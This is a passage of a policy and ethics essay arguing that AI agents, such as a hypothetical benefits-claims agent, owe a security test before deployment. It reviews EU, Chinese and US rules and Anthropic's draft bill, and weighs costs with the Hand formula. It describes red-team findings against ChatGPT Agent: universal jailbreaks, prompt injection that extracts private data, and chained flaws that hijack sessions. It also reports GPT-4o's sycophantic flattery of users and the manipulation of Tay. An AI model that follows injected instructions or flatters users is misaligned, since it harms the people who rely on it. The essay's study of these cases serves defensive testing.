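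Under the regulation, a firm may use a test environment that belongs to an exchange or a vendor, but it remains fully responsible for the testing and for any necessary changes. For each material change to the software, the firm must record what was changed, when, who made the change, and who approved it.

Most of these duties apply only to algorithms that lead to the execution of orders. Software that only recommends a trade needs no sign-off. The same limit would exempt the benefits agent while it only advises caseworkers, although a slanted summary could mislead them.

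The tests in Articles 5 to 8 mainly check reliability. "Unintended" behaviour could include behaviour that an outsider provokes, but these articles don't require the firm to consider attackers. A separate article on security requires simulated cyberattacks once a year. A firm could therefore satisfy the rules on deployment with an algorithm that nobody has tried to manipulate.

### High-risk systems in the EU

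The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mentions attackers. It treats software that public authorities use to grant or refuse essential benefits as high-risk, so it covers the benefits agent.

Article 9 requires the provider, here the supplier of the agent, to test the system before selling it or before anyone puts it into service. The provider must set its metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" in advance, so the Act requires a pass mark but lets the provider choose it. If the supplier had allowed up to 5% of attacks to succeed, the first version of the benefits agent would have passed, since 3% succeeded. A regulator could object that 5% is not appropriate for a system that pays out public money, but would have no official figure to cite.

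Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their use, outputs or performance. It lists poisoned data, poisoned components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Prompt injection isn't listed, but it fits the general description. Article 15 does not explicitly require a security test, but the need for one follows from Article 9, which requires testing to show that the system meets the Act's other requirements.

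For most high-risk uses, including benefits, the supplier also certifies its own compliance, with no outside body involved. A supplier's own tests can be misleading, as Nasr and colleagues showed by attacking 12 defences. The office has duties such as human oversight and monitoring, but it does not have to repeat the supplier's tests. If the office substantially modifies the agent or puts its own name on it, the office becomes the provider and takes over the duty to test.

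These rules were supposed to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to give companies until December 2027 for uses such as screening CVs and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the proposal tied the start to the availability of technical standards or official guidance, but no later than 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to make these fixed start dates. On that timetable, a supplier who sells the benefits agent in December 2026 has no duty under Article 9 to test it first.

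The delay may be longer for that agent. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, systems that public authorities are already using when the rules take effect have until August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly. An office that installs an untested agent early could therefore keep using it for years.

#### Trials on real applicants

The Act allows testing outside a protected environment as well as within one. Articles 57 to 59 cover regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops and tries out a system under an authority's supervision. The authority can suspend the trial if it finds a serious risk. Participants who follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith are exempt from administrative fines, but remain liable for harm to other people. At the end they receive a report they can use as evidence of compliance. This gives companies a reason to join, but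 it also makes it easier to mistake participation for technical validation, an error Singh and colleagues warn about.

Article 60 of the EU AI Act allows providers to test a system in real conditions outside a regulatory sandbox before it is on the market. An authority must approve the provider's test plan, but the plan can count as approved if the authority does not respond within 30 days. The trial may last up to six months and may be extended once by up to another six. Participants must normally give informed consent, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

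The benefits office would struggle to meet the last two conditions. Someone who needs the office to pay for a refrigerator may not feel free to refuse to join its trial. And although the office can reverse a refused claim, it cannot take back a claimant's address once the agent has given it to a former partner.

### The largest models

Separate duties apply to developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that could spread through the economy or society. Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models, carry out and document adversarial testing, and protect the models against theft and tampering. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can restrict a model's availability, order its recall, or fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros,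 whichever is higher.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Developers can estimate that figure before training starts. Tech Policy Press calls such a threshold "a screen, not a definition of risk", because developers can stay just below it, better algorithms achieve more with less computation, and a little further training can give a model new abilities without taking it over the threshold. The Commission can also designate models on other grounds, which partly solves this problem.

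Article 55 sets no deadline for the testing. Under one of the Act's introductory recitals, the evaluations should take place particularly before a model first goes on the market, but recitals only help to interpret the binding text. The tests concern large-scale dangers such as help with weapons, so they don't replace the benefits office's own tests.

### China's numerical pass marks

In China, providers must pass a security assessment and register before they open a generative AI service to the public if the service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, describes what the assessment should contain. The standard is only recommended, as "GB/T" indicates, but providers who want to register have good reason to follow it.

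The standard requires reviewers to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software must also check at least 10% of the training data, and at least 98% of those items must pass. To test the finished service, the provider must compile at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including discrimination, leaks of personal data and content that violates "core socialist values". In a sample of at least 1,000 answers, at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer.

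The figures are weak evidence of security. A service can pass even if it answers one question in ten unacceptably, but a fraud ring needs only one method that works. The questions are also fixed, so they don't simulate an attacker who adapts. The standard mostly measures what a service says to ordinary users, much of it political, rather than whether outsiders can take control of the service. Still, it shows that an official body can set written pass marks, and two assessors who apply them to the same sample should reach much the same result.

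### US federal agencies

The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) binds American federal agencies in their own use of AI. It defines a use as "high-impact" if the system's output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on people's rights or safety. Its list of presumptively high-impact uses includes decisions about access to government benefits.

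The agency must test the system before deployment, under conditions that reflect its expected real use, and prepare a plan for reducing the risks. If it cannot see the supplier's code or model, it must still test the system another way, such as by sending it queries and examining the answers. This rule is more useful to a benefits office than the European one because it puts the duty on the body that knows the forms and the applicants.

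An agency that does not meet the minimum requirements must stop using the system. But its chief AI officer can waive a requirement after finding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. Limited pilot projects are exempt under certain conditions. The same agency thus runs the test, judges the results, and decides on exceptions. The memorandum does not set a required number of attacks or a maximum failure rate.

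### How American policy on new models changed in 2026

M-25-21 covers only what agencies use. For systems that companies release, the federal government relied on voluntary tests. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have given CAISI access to models before deployment, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, bringing the total to five laboratories. CAISI could tell a developer what it had found but could not stop a release.

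President Trump's order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), kept participation voluntary. It directed several agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. The order set no pass mark and no consequence for a bad result, and stated that these provisions did not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that the order could not lawfully have created a licensing requirement without authority from Congress.

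Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, as the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recounts.

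The order followed reports that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse. Their work was in effect a security test, but it took place after release, and nobody had published a criterion for failing it. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the decision was not based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold.

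Access returned on 1 July. According to the Atlantic Council, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, while Mythos 5 would go only to approved American organisations. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, so other developers could not use them to learn what requirements their own models would have to meet.

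On 26 June OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. The government had requested the limited release, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given its approval, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

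The framework the June order called for was ready in early August, but the White House did not publish it. Officials gave staff from the leading companies an overview in person, according to Axios reporting cited by Techdirt. The testing criteria and the list of covered models remained secret. The framework does not cover models whose weights anyone can download, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), even though nobody can withdraw such a model after release.

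#### Licensing in practice

Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who may use it early and when everyone else may. Developers cooperate because they saw what happened to Anthropic. The law firm Spencer Fane also considers the scheme coercive in practice, because criminal penalties stood behind the order. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of limits. In October, he still found it unclear which models the framework covered and who had been allowed to read it (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

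The release of GPT-5.6 looks like licensing. OpenAI showed the model to the government, held back the general launch, and went ahead 12 days later with approval. But this is only one case, and it began with a request that OpenAI could in theory have refused. As long as the criteria remain secret, outsiders cannot tell whether later models had to pass anything.

For the duty to test first, whether the outcome depends on a test matters more than whether this is called a licence. A developer that wanted to comply would not know what its model had to resist, how well it had to resist it, or who would judge. Even rule 4, despite its gaps, gives an office more guidance on what to do.

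### Who has to prove what

In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that would give the courts the final decision. The draft requires developers to test their most powerful models, disclose the findings and have independent evaluators review them, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The framework on which Anthropic based the draft would cover only developers of very large models with more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

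Under Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 1 billion dollars in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. The department would then have to make its case to a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend the model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and CNA.

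The trading rules and the AI Act put the burden of proof on the company releasing the system. A trading firm may not deploy its algorithm until someone has authorised it, and a European supplier will have to document its system's compliance before selling it. Each has to show that it did the required work, but not that the system is secure, which would be impossible to prove. Both sets of rules keep a system off the market if this evidence is missing, whereas Anthropic's draft would leave the model on the market.

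Suppose an evaluator estimates a 5% chance that a new model will help someone carry out a cyberattack that does a billion dollars in damage within a year. A developer who had to show that the risk was acceptably low would probably have to add safeguards before releasing the model. If the government instead has to prove that the danger is "imminent", its lawyers must persuade a judge that a 5% chance over a year qualifies, and they could easily lose.

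The effect is greater for a model that nobody has tested properly. The developer would have broken its duty to test, but the government could not block the model for that alone. The Commerce Department would need evidence of danger, which the missing test might have supplied. Independent evaluation reduces this problem if the evaluators are thorough. Stanciuc reports that the draft sets no standards or licensing for evaluators, and that the developer could pay them if the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

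The June shutdown would have been much harder under these terms. The Commerce Department would have had to use Amazon's findings to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic could have argued in court that other models had the same abilities. Hashim (2026) concludes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft arguably makes preventing a dangerous release legally harder than it is today.

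There are still reasons to put the burden on the government. Bullock, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, notes that a president who dislikes a company could easily abuse an emergency power to shut down its models. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that argument because it lost access to its own best products for nearly three weeks, but others share the concern.

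In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a free speech case, the US Supreme Court ruled that a film censor who wants to ban a film must go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether a model's weights count as speech but wants any scheme for licensing them to include First Amendment protections.

The draft's main rival is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte and several colleagues from both parties introduced on 23 July. It would require risk plans, incident reports and independent audits, with stricter duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also create licences for organisations that verify models, which the government could revoke if their work proved unreliable.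 Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for such verification, welcomes the bill but wants the government to have the power to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of its draft bill that overrides state laws. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, says the aim on blocking models is to let the Commerce Department ask a court to stop a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards", in a statement that thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. That would be easier to prove than an imminent catastrophe, because tests can measure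 both capabilities and safeguards before anyone gets hurt.

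## The argument for a duty to test first

While the EU's rules for high-risk systems are on hold, the AI Act does not oblige anyone to test the benefits agent before the office uses it. The office might still owe a test to the people whom the agent affects. An argument for such a moral duty runs as follows:

1. Rollout exposes people who have not agreed to it to a risk of harm, including harm by attackers.
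2. Testing beforehand would reveal a substantial part of that risk.
3. Testing is affordable relative to the harm it averts.
4. Anyone who exposes others to a risk owes them precautions that are effective and affordable.
5. So nobody may roll out an untested system.

Premise 4 is the moral principle. According to premises 2 and 3, testing is the kind of precaution this principle requires, and according to premise 1, there are people to whom the office owes that precaution. The conclusion is a prohibition on deploying untested systems because a test protects people only if it happens before they face the risk.

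The argument supports testing a system only if all the premises are true of that system. Several of the objections start from systems for which a premise is false.

### Risk without consent

The benefits office chooses the agent, but much of the risk falls on applicants, who cannot take their claim to a different office. A woman in hiding from a former partner may not know that software reads the file with her address in it.

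Smith (2024) reports in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* that many philosophers accept a right not to be exposed to a risk of harm, in addition to the right not to be harmed. On this view, the office wrongs the woman by leaving her address open to theft, even if nobody ever steals it. Taken strictly, though, the right would forbid almost everything, since even driving to work puts pedestrians at some risk. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Permitting any risk whose total benefits exceed its total harms would avoid the problem, but it would also allow the office to leave a few people open to violence so that thousands of others get their money sooner.

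Smith looks for a solution in the concept of risk, by distinguishing how probable a harm is from whether it would happen in the normal course of events. This distinction could matter for security. Few applicants have a violent former partner, so a leak may be improbable, but if such a partner attacked an unprotected agent, the leak would not be surprising.

The argument for testing requires only that people who impose a risk on others without their agreement owe them something in return, which premise 4 specifies. It does not require the stronger claim of an absolute right.

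The office could instead ask everyone to consent. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society and explains why informed consent, the usual standard in medical research, doesn't suit such experiments. Nobody can identify everyone whom the technology might affect. If each of them had a veto, one person could block something that helps thousands. The information a rational person would want before agreeing may also not exist yet. This lack of information is worst for an untested system, because the office can't tell applicants how well the agent resists attack until somebody has attacked it.

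#### Consenting users and trivial systems

A programmer who knowingly installs an untested experimental agent on a spare computer has agreed to the risk and exposes no one else to it. Premise 1 is false in this case, so the argument rightly gives no reason to demand a test.

Such cases are rarer than they seem. Once the programmer connects the agent to an email account, an attacker who takes over the agent can read what other people wrote and send them messages in the programmer's name, and those people never agreed to that risk. Customers who click "accept" on an untested product give some consent, but it hardly covers a risk the seller has never measured.

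Trivial systems are another exception. The Algo.Rules leave out pocket calculators, and hiring attackers to test a tool that suggests file names for scanned letters would be excessive. A proportionate duty would allow for such cases. In *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions*, Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues (2025) base such a duty for schools on a scale of six levels of automation. They propose gradual testing, from small prototype tests in a controlled setting to field experiments. They recommend it for the lower three levels and want to require it for the upper three, where the teacher at times hands oversight to the software. They argue that treating all systems alike would either create needless red tape or underestimate the consequences of some of them.

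By the same reasoning, the benefits agent needs testing, because no caseworker reviews its small payments. But a system's degree of automation is a poor guide to its security. The file-naming tool makes no important decisions, but it opens every PDF that applicants upload. If it can also write to the case files, so can an attacker who takes control of it. Someone therefore has to find out what a system can access before calling it trivial, although this takes almost no time for a device as simple as a pocket calculator.

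### What testing has caught and missed

Nobody has a complete list of any system's weaknesses, so nobody can say exactly what share testing finds. The best evidence comes from systems tested both before and after release, and from systems that failed soon after passing their tests.

#### ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent on 17 July 2025. It browses the web, runs code, and can work with a user's email and files. Testers found serious weaknesses both before and after its release.

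OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes what testers found before release. UK AISI attacked the safeguards that stop the product from helping people make biological weapons. In four rounds of attack and repair, it found seven universal attacks, each a single method that gets around the safeguards for many requests. The institute began with an older model and earlier safeguards, but the seven attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI patched them all. In a separate exercise, 16 people with doctorates relevant to biosafety made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI either fixed the cause or decided on review that the content was permissible.

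Those tests concerned users who ask for forbidden help. Several cybersecurity organisations also tried prompt injection before release. OpenAI keeps the details of their attacks secret but gives some results for the model without its surrounding safeguards. In one set of scenarios, a web page was designed to make the model fetch private data and pass it on. The model resisted in 67% of cases, compared with 75% for a version of its predecessor, Operator. OpenAI launched the product with extra restrictions, such as disabling its memory of earlier conversations and limiting what its code could send over the network.

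CAISI found two further flaws after the release. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the center used early access to learn how the system was built, but attacked the product only once it was public. Its team first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. The team then combined them with prompt injection, and the full attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have remotely controlled the computers the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that the center's research led to security improvements.

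UK AISI's work started in May, continued through the launch of GPT-5 in August, and produced more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. The institute had help that a criminal would not have, including the written reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models and an account exempt from OpenAI's system for banning users.

A critic can point out that months of expert testing before the launch missed a way to hijack users' sessions. A supporter of premise 2 can answer that the flaws were probably already there, and that a team with the right mix of skills found them within eight weeks of the launch. If CAISI had attacked the product in June, it might have found them then. That is a fair answer, but if supporters give it for every missed flaw, no evidence could count against the premise. It is fairer to judge testing by what competent testers would have tried at the time. By that standard,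 ChatGPT Agent does count against the premise, since even CAISI's specialists first judged the two flaws harmless.

#### Tay

The case of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users taught to post offensive messages in 2016, is easier to judge. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Microsoft says it built in a lot of filtering, ran extensive studies with diverse groups of users, and stress-tested Tay under various conditions, "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". A group of Twitter users then exploited a vulnerability in a coordinated attack.

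Studies of people who want a pleasant conversation reveal little about how hostile users will behave. In 2016 it was easy to predict that some Twitter users would try to make a company's chatbot say vile things. Tay is therefore good evidence that an organisation can test at length, feel comfortable with the results, and still leave out the attackers it should have worried about most. It is only weak evidence against security testing.

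#### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how a company can fail to act on a warning from its own testers, although no attacker was involved. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company had tested several changes separately and each looked like an improvement, but together they may have caused the problem.

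Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the good results. It finished the rollout on 25 April, began to withdraw the update three days later, and has since called the launch "the wrong call".

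This case doesn't refute premise 2, because people who tried the model before release did notice something. But testing prevents no harm if the organisation releases the system anyway. The duty to test first must therefore include a duty to act on the results, which rule 4's sentence on testing leaves out. OpenAI now says it will block a launch over behaviour problems even when the evidence is only qualitative. Likewise, if a tester feels uneasy about the system but can't say why, the benefits office should delay the decision until somebody has looked into it.

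#### How large a part

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so skilled testers can expect to find some. This supports premise 2, but it also suggests that skilled attackers would find some too, and it doesn't show how much the testers missed.

The benefits office could roughly estimate how many weaknesses the system has by having two teams attack the same version independently. Suppose one team finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The first team has found six of the second team's ten, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the weaknesses, there are about 20 in total (12 / 0.6), of which the two teams together have found 16. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to find the same easy weaknesses, which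 they probably do. Like any test result, it also covers only the kinds of attack that the testers tried.

On this evidence, premise 2 is true if "a substantial part" means many weaknesses that an attacker could have used, but false if it means nearly all such weaknesses.

### What a test is worth

Negligence law has a way to decide whether a precaution is too burdensome. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, the American judge Learned Hand (1947) had to decide whether the owner of a barge, the *Anna C*, had been careless. In January 1944, workers from a tug adjusted the ropes that held a row of barges to a pier in New York. The row broke loose, a tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*, and the barge sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had left 21 hours before the row broke loose. If he had been aboard, he would have noticed the leak, and two tugs with pumps could have kept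 the barge afloat.

Hand reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of the precaution (B). The owner is negligent for not taking the precaution if:

B < P × L

A security test reduces the probability of a successful attack but doesn't bring it to zero, so P × L would exaggerate its value. Feldman and Kim (2005), in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, show that in such cases the right comparison is with the change in probability, ΔP:

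B < ΔP × L

Suppose the supplier sells the benefits agent to 250 towns, each of which lets it pay out up to 200,000 euros a month. If fraud rings found an attack that worked everywhere and collected that much in every town, the loss would be 50 million euros. Suppose also that a test costs 200,000 euros and reduces the chance of this from 2% to 1%. The test is then worth:

(0.02 − 0.01) × 50,000,000 = 500,000 euros

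That is two and a half times its price, so by Hand's standard it would be negligent to skip it.

The 2% and the 1% are guesses, because a product that nobody has used has no history of losses. Hand put no figures into his own formula. The office can still work out how wrong the guesses would have to be to change the answer. For a loss of 50 million euros, the test pays for itself if it lowers the chance of that loss by at least 0.4 percentage points. If it lowers the chance by one percentage point, it pays for itself when the loss is at least 20 million euros. The calculation leaves out the harm that delay does to honest applicants, which could outweigh the benefit of testing first in a close case.

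#### One town on its own

By the same calculation, if a single town can lose at most 200,000 euros, cutting the chance of that loss by one percentage point is worth 2,000 euros. That might pay for a day or two of a professional tester's time. If only money counts, premise 3 is false for a small office that builds its own agent and wants a 200,000-euro test.

The risk to people in hiding makes the loss larger, but not necessarily large enough. To justify the remaining 198,000 euros at the same reduction in risk, the town would have to count a leaked address as a loss of almost 20 million euros. Cheaper precautions are more sensible. The 250 towns could share one test of the common parts for 800 euros each. A town acting alone could match its testing to the stakes by removing the agent's power to approve payments, blocking its access to sensitive addresses, and spending a few thousand euros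 before rollout to test that both changes work.

#### When someone else has already paid

A precaution is also worth less if somebody else has already reduced the risk. Feldman and Kim give an example in which an accident would cost $1,000 and has a 10% chance of happening if nobody does anything. The person who might cause it can prevent it for $60, and the potential victim can halve the chance for $40. If neither acts, both are negligent, because $60 is less than the expected loss of $100, and $40 is less than the $50 that the victim's precaution would save.

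Suppose the victim has already spent the 40 dollars. The remaining expected loss is 50 dollars, so the other party is not negligent for declining to spend 60 to remove it. The victim's precaution and the remaining risk together cost 90 dollars, although the other party could have prevented the accident entirely for 60. Feldman and Kim conclude that Hand's rule, applied this way, may not produce the efficient result that economists usually attribute to it.

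Suppliers could exploit this. If the towns have spent heavily on checks that catch wrongful payments, the supplier can say that testing its agent would add too little to be worth the price. Modern economists more often use a version of the rule that avoids this problem, in which each party is judged as if the other had taken the efficient amount of care. In the example, it is efficient for the potential injurer to spend 60 dollars and the victim nothing, so the injurer can't use the victim's caution as an excuse for spending less. For the benefits agent, it's probably most efficient for the supplier to pay for testing everything the towns have in common, since one test serves all 250.

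### What people who impose a risk owe

Hand's formula adds up gains and losses as if they all belonged to one person. It can show that a test is worth the burden, but not that the office *owes* the test to the woman in hiding. The argument needs premise 4 to establish that duty.

Van de Poel finds a basis for this duty in the ethics of research on human beings. He compared three sets of rules: the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the American Common Rule. Nearly all their requirements serve one of four principles, which he translated into 16 conditions for introducing experimental technology. The table lists some of them.

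| Principle | Conditions | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | Use other reasonable ways of learning about the risks first; contain the risks; scale up deliberately; be able to stop | Attack a sealed copy, then start with a few small payments |
| Do good | Have reason to expect a social benefit; assign responsibilities clearly | Expect quicker payments; name the person who can stop the agent |
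| Respect autonomy | Inform people; get approval from a democratically legitimate body; let people withdraw | Tell applicants about the agent; ask the town council; offer a caseworker instead |
| Be just | Protect vulnerable people; share risks and benefits fairly; reverse harm or compensate for it | Keep the addresses of people in hiding away from the agent; repay losses |

The first condition on his list comes very close to a duty to test before deployment. It requires people to exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about a technology's risks, such as laboratory and field tests, before introducing it into society. The Nuremberg Code similarly forbids medical researchers to experiment on people to learn something they could find out another way.

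Van de Poel does not conclude that nobody may roll out an untested system. He regards all 16 conditions as prima facie duties, which bind unless a stronger moral reason overrides them, and he doesn't want them used as a checklist. They also apply only to experimental technology, meaning technology with which people have little practical experience, so they don't cover a new bridge of a familiar design. An agent that many towns had used for years would be less experimental than a new one, though attackers would also have had years to study it.

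He also doubts that testing can reveal everything. Some effects appear only once people use a technology, and by then they may depend on it too much to give it up. He therefore also asks for containment and gradual expansion. An office that tested its agent thoroughly and then switched it on for every applicant at once would meet one of his conditions but ignore others.

#### Elixir Sulfanilamide

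The strongest example supporting premise 4 is a medicine that killed more than 100 Americans in the autumn of 1937. Doctors had safely used sulfanilamide tablets and powder against streptococcal infections for some time. The S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell the drug as a liquid, and its chief chemist found that it dissolved in diethylene glycol, a deadly poison normally used as antifreeze. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, reports that the company's laboratory tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity.

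The company sent out 633 shipments. *Elixirs, diluents* (1995) puts the death toll at 105. Many of the victims were children with sore throats, and they died in severe pain from what looked like kidney failure. According to Ballentine, a few simple animal experiments would have revealed the danger, and medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys.

Selling the untested medicine was legal until Congress passed a new drug law in 1938. The Food and Drug Administration could seize the bottles only because the word "elixir" implied that they contained alcohol, which they did not. Yet few people would say that the company did nothing wrong, so the duty it breached can't have come from the law.

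The company's owner, Samuel Massengill, denied any responsibility, saying that he and his chemists "not once could have foreseen the unlooked-for results". But they failed to foresee the deaths because they had not checked whether the drug was safe, which would have required only a few animals and an afternoon with the medical journals. Ignorance excuses only people who have taken reasonable steps to find out. An office that says it had no idea its agent would follow instructions hidden in a PDF is in Massengill's position if it never tested the agent with such a PDF.

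The recall was very successful by most measures. Nearly all of the agency's 239 field inspectors and chemists joined the search, and officials recovered more than 97% of the 240 gallons, but patients had already drunk the rest. Promising to withdraw a product quickly is a poor substitute for testing it when the harm is irreversible, as it is when somebody's address leaks.

The elixir was poisonous whether or not anyone tried to exploit it, so a cheap animal test would almost certainly have revealed the danger. A security test of an agent costs more and is less conclusive. The elixir case therefore shows that people have a duty to others to run cheap, decisive tests, but a duty to run expensive, inconclusive ones needs further support from a calculation like Hand's.

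#### The attacker's share of the blame

The Massengill case differs from fraud against the benefits agent because nobody attacked Massengill's customers. When a fraud ring tricks the agent, the obvious wrongdoer is the ring, not the office, just as a burglar who climbs through an open window still commits the burglary. Why, then, should the office have to prevent other people's crimes?

The opinion in the barge case partly supports this objection. Hand mentioned an earlier case in which a judge excused the owner of an unattended boat after boys maliciously cast it loose. Hand said that case had no bearing on the *Anna C*, where the workers had been careless rather than malicious.

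The best reply is that the office can foresee the attack. Hand held the barge owner responsible even though other people had failed to secure the ropes. Crews were moving barges in and out of a crowded harbour all day, so it was reasonable to expect that somebody would do the work badly, and the owner had to allow for that. If people have to guard against predictable carelessness, it is hard to see why they may ignore equally predictable malice.

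Organisations that deploy AI agents can foresee attacks on them. NIST reports that participants in a public competition attacked 13 leading models and hijacked each at least once. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, it acknowledged that people might discover new universal attacks after the release, and it set up a reward programme and a repair team in case they did. A benefits office that pays out money based on uploaded documents has even more reason to expect attacks, because people were forging payslips long before it used an agent.

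The comparison with an open window is also misleading, because a householder mostly risks their own belongings, while the office keeps other people's addresses and medical letters. The office is more like a hotel that leaves its guests' safe unlocked. If someone steals from the safe, the thief is guilty of theft, but the hotel has also failed its guests.

Blaming the office does not have to make the attacker less guilty. The court in the barge case divided the loss from the sinking equally among the barge's owner, the tug's owner and the company that had chartered the tug. How much each party should pay is a separate question from whether it did something wrong.

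Foreseeability also limits what the office owes. It has to predict that some applicants will hide sentences in their documents, but not the exact wording. An office that tested for the attacks it could expect has done its duty, even if an attacker succeeds with a method that no competent tester would have thought of. CAISI's combination of flaws in ChatGPT Agent may have been such a method.

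## Objections to a general rule, and narrower versions of it

The argument for testing the benefits agent doesn't hold for every algorithmic system. A general rule would also bind people whose systems harm nobody else, or whose tests cost more than they could save. Some critics argue that compulsory testing can do more harm than the products it holds back.

### The cost of waiting

The best evidence on delay comes from medicine. Starting in 1938, American drug companies had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. In 1962 Congress also required companies to prove that a new drug worked, gave the FDA control over tests on patients, and removed the deadline for the agency to decide.

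In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Peltzman (1973) compared the number of new drugs introduced before and after the 1962 law. The average fell from 41.5 new chemical substances a year in 1951–1962 to 16.1 a year in 1963–1970. To estimate what would have happened under the old law, he built a statistical model of the earlier period, based mainly on the size of the drug market. The model predicted about 41 new substances a year, so he attributed the whole decline to the 1962 law.

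Peltzman found that ineffective drugs made up about the same share of new drugs as before, and concluded that an arbitrary quota would have had much the same effect. Patients would still have gained if the missing drugs had been useless, but he estimated that they lost $300 to $400 million a year in benefits from drugs that never appeared, and another $50 million through weaker price competition. They saved perhaps $100 million on useless drugs. The net effect resembled a 5 to 10% tax on all drug purchases.

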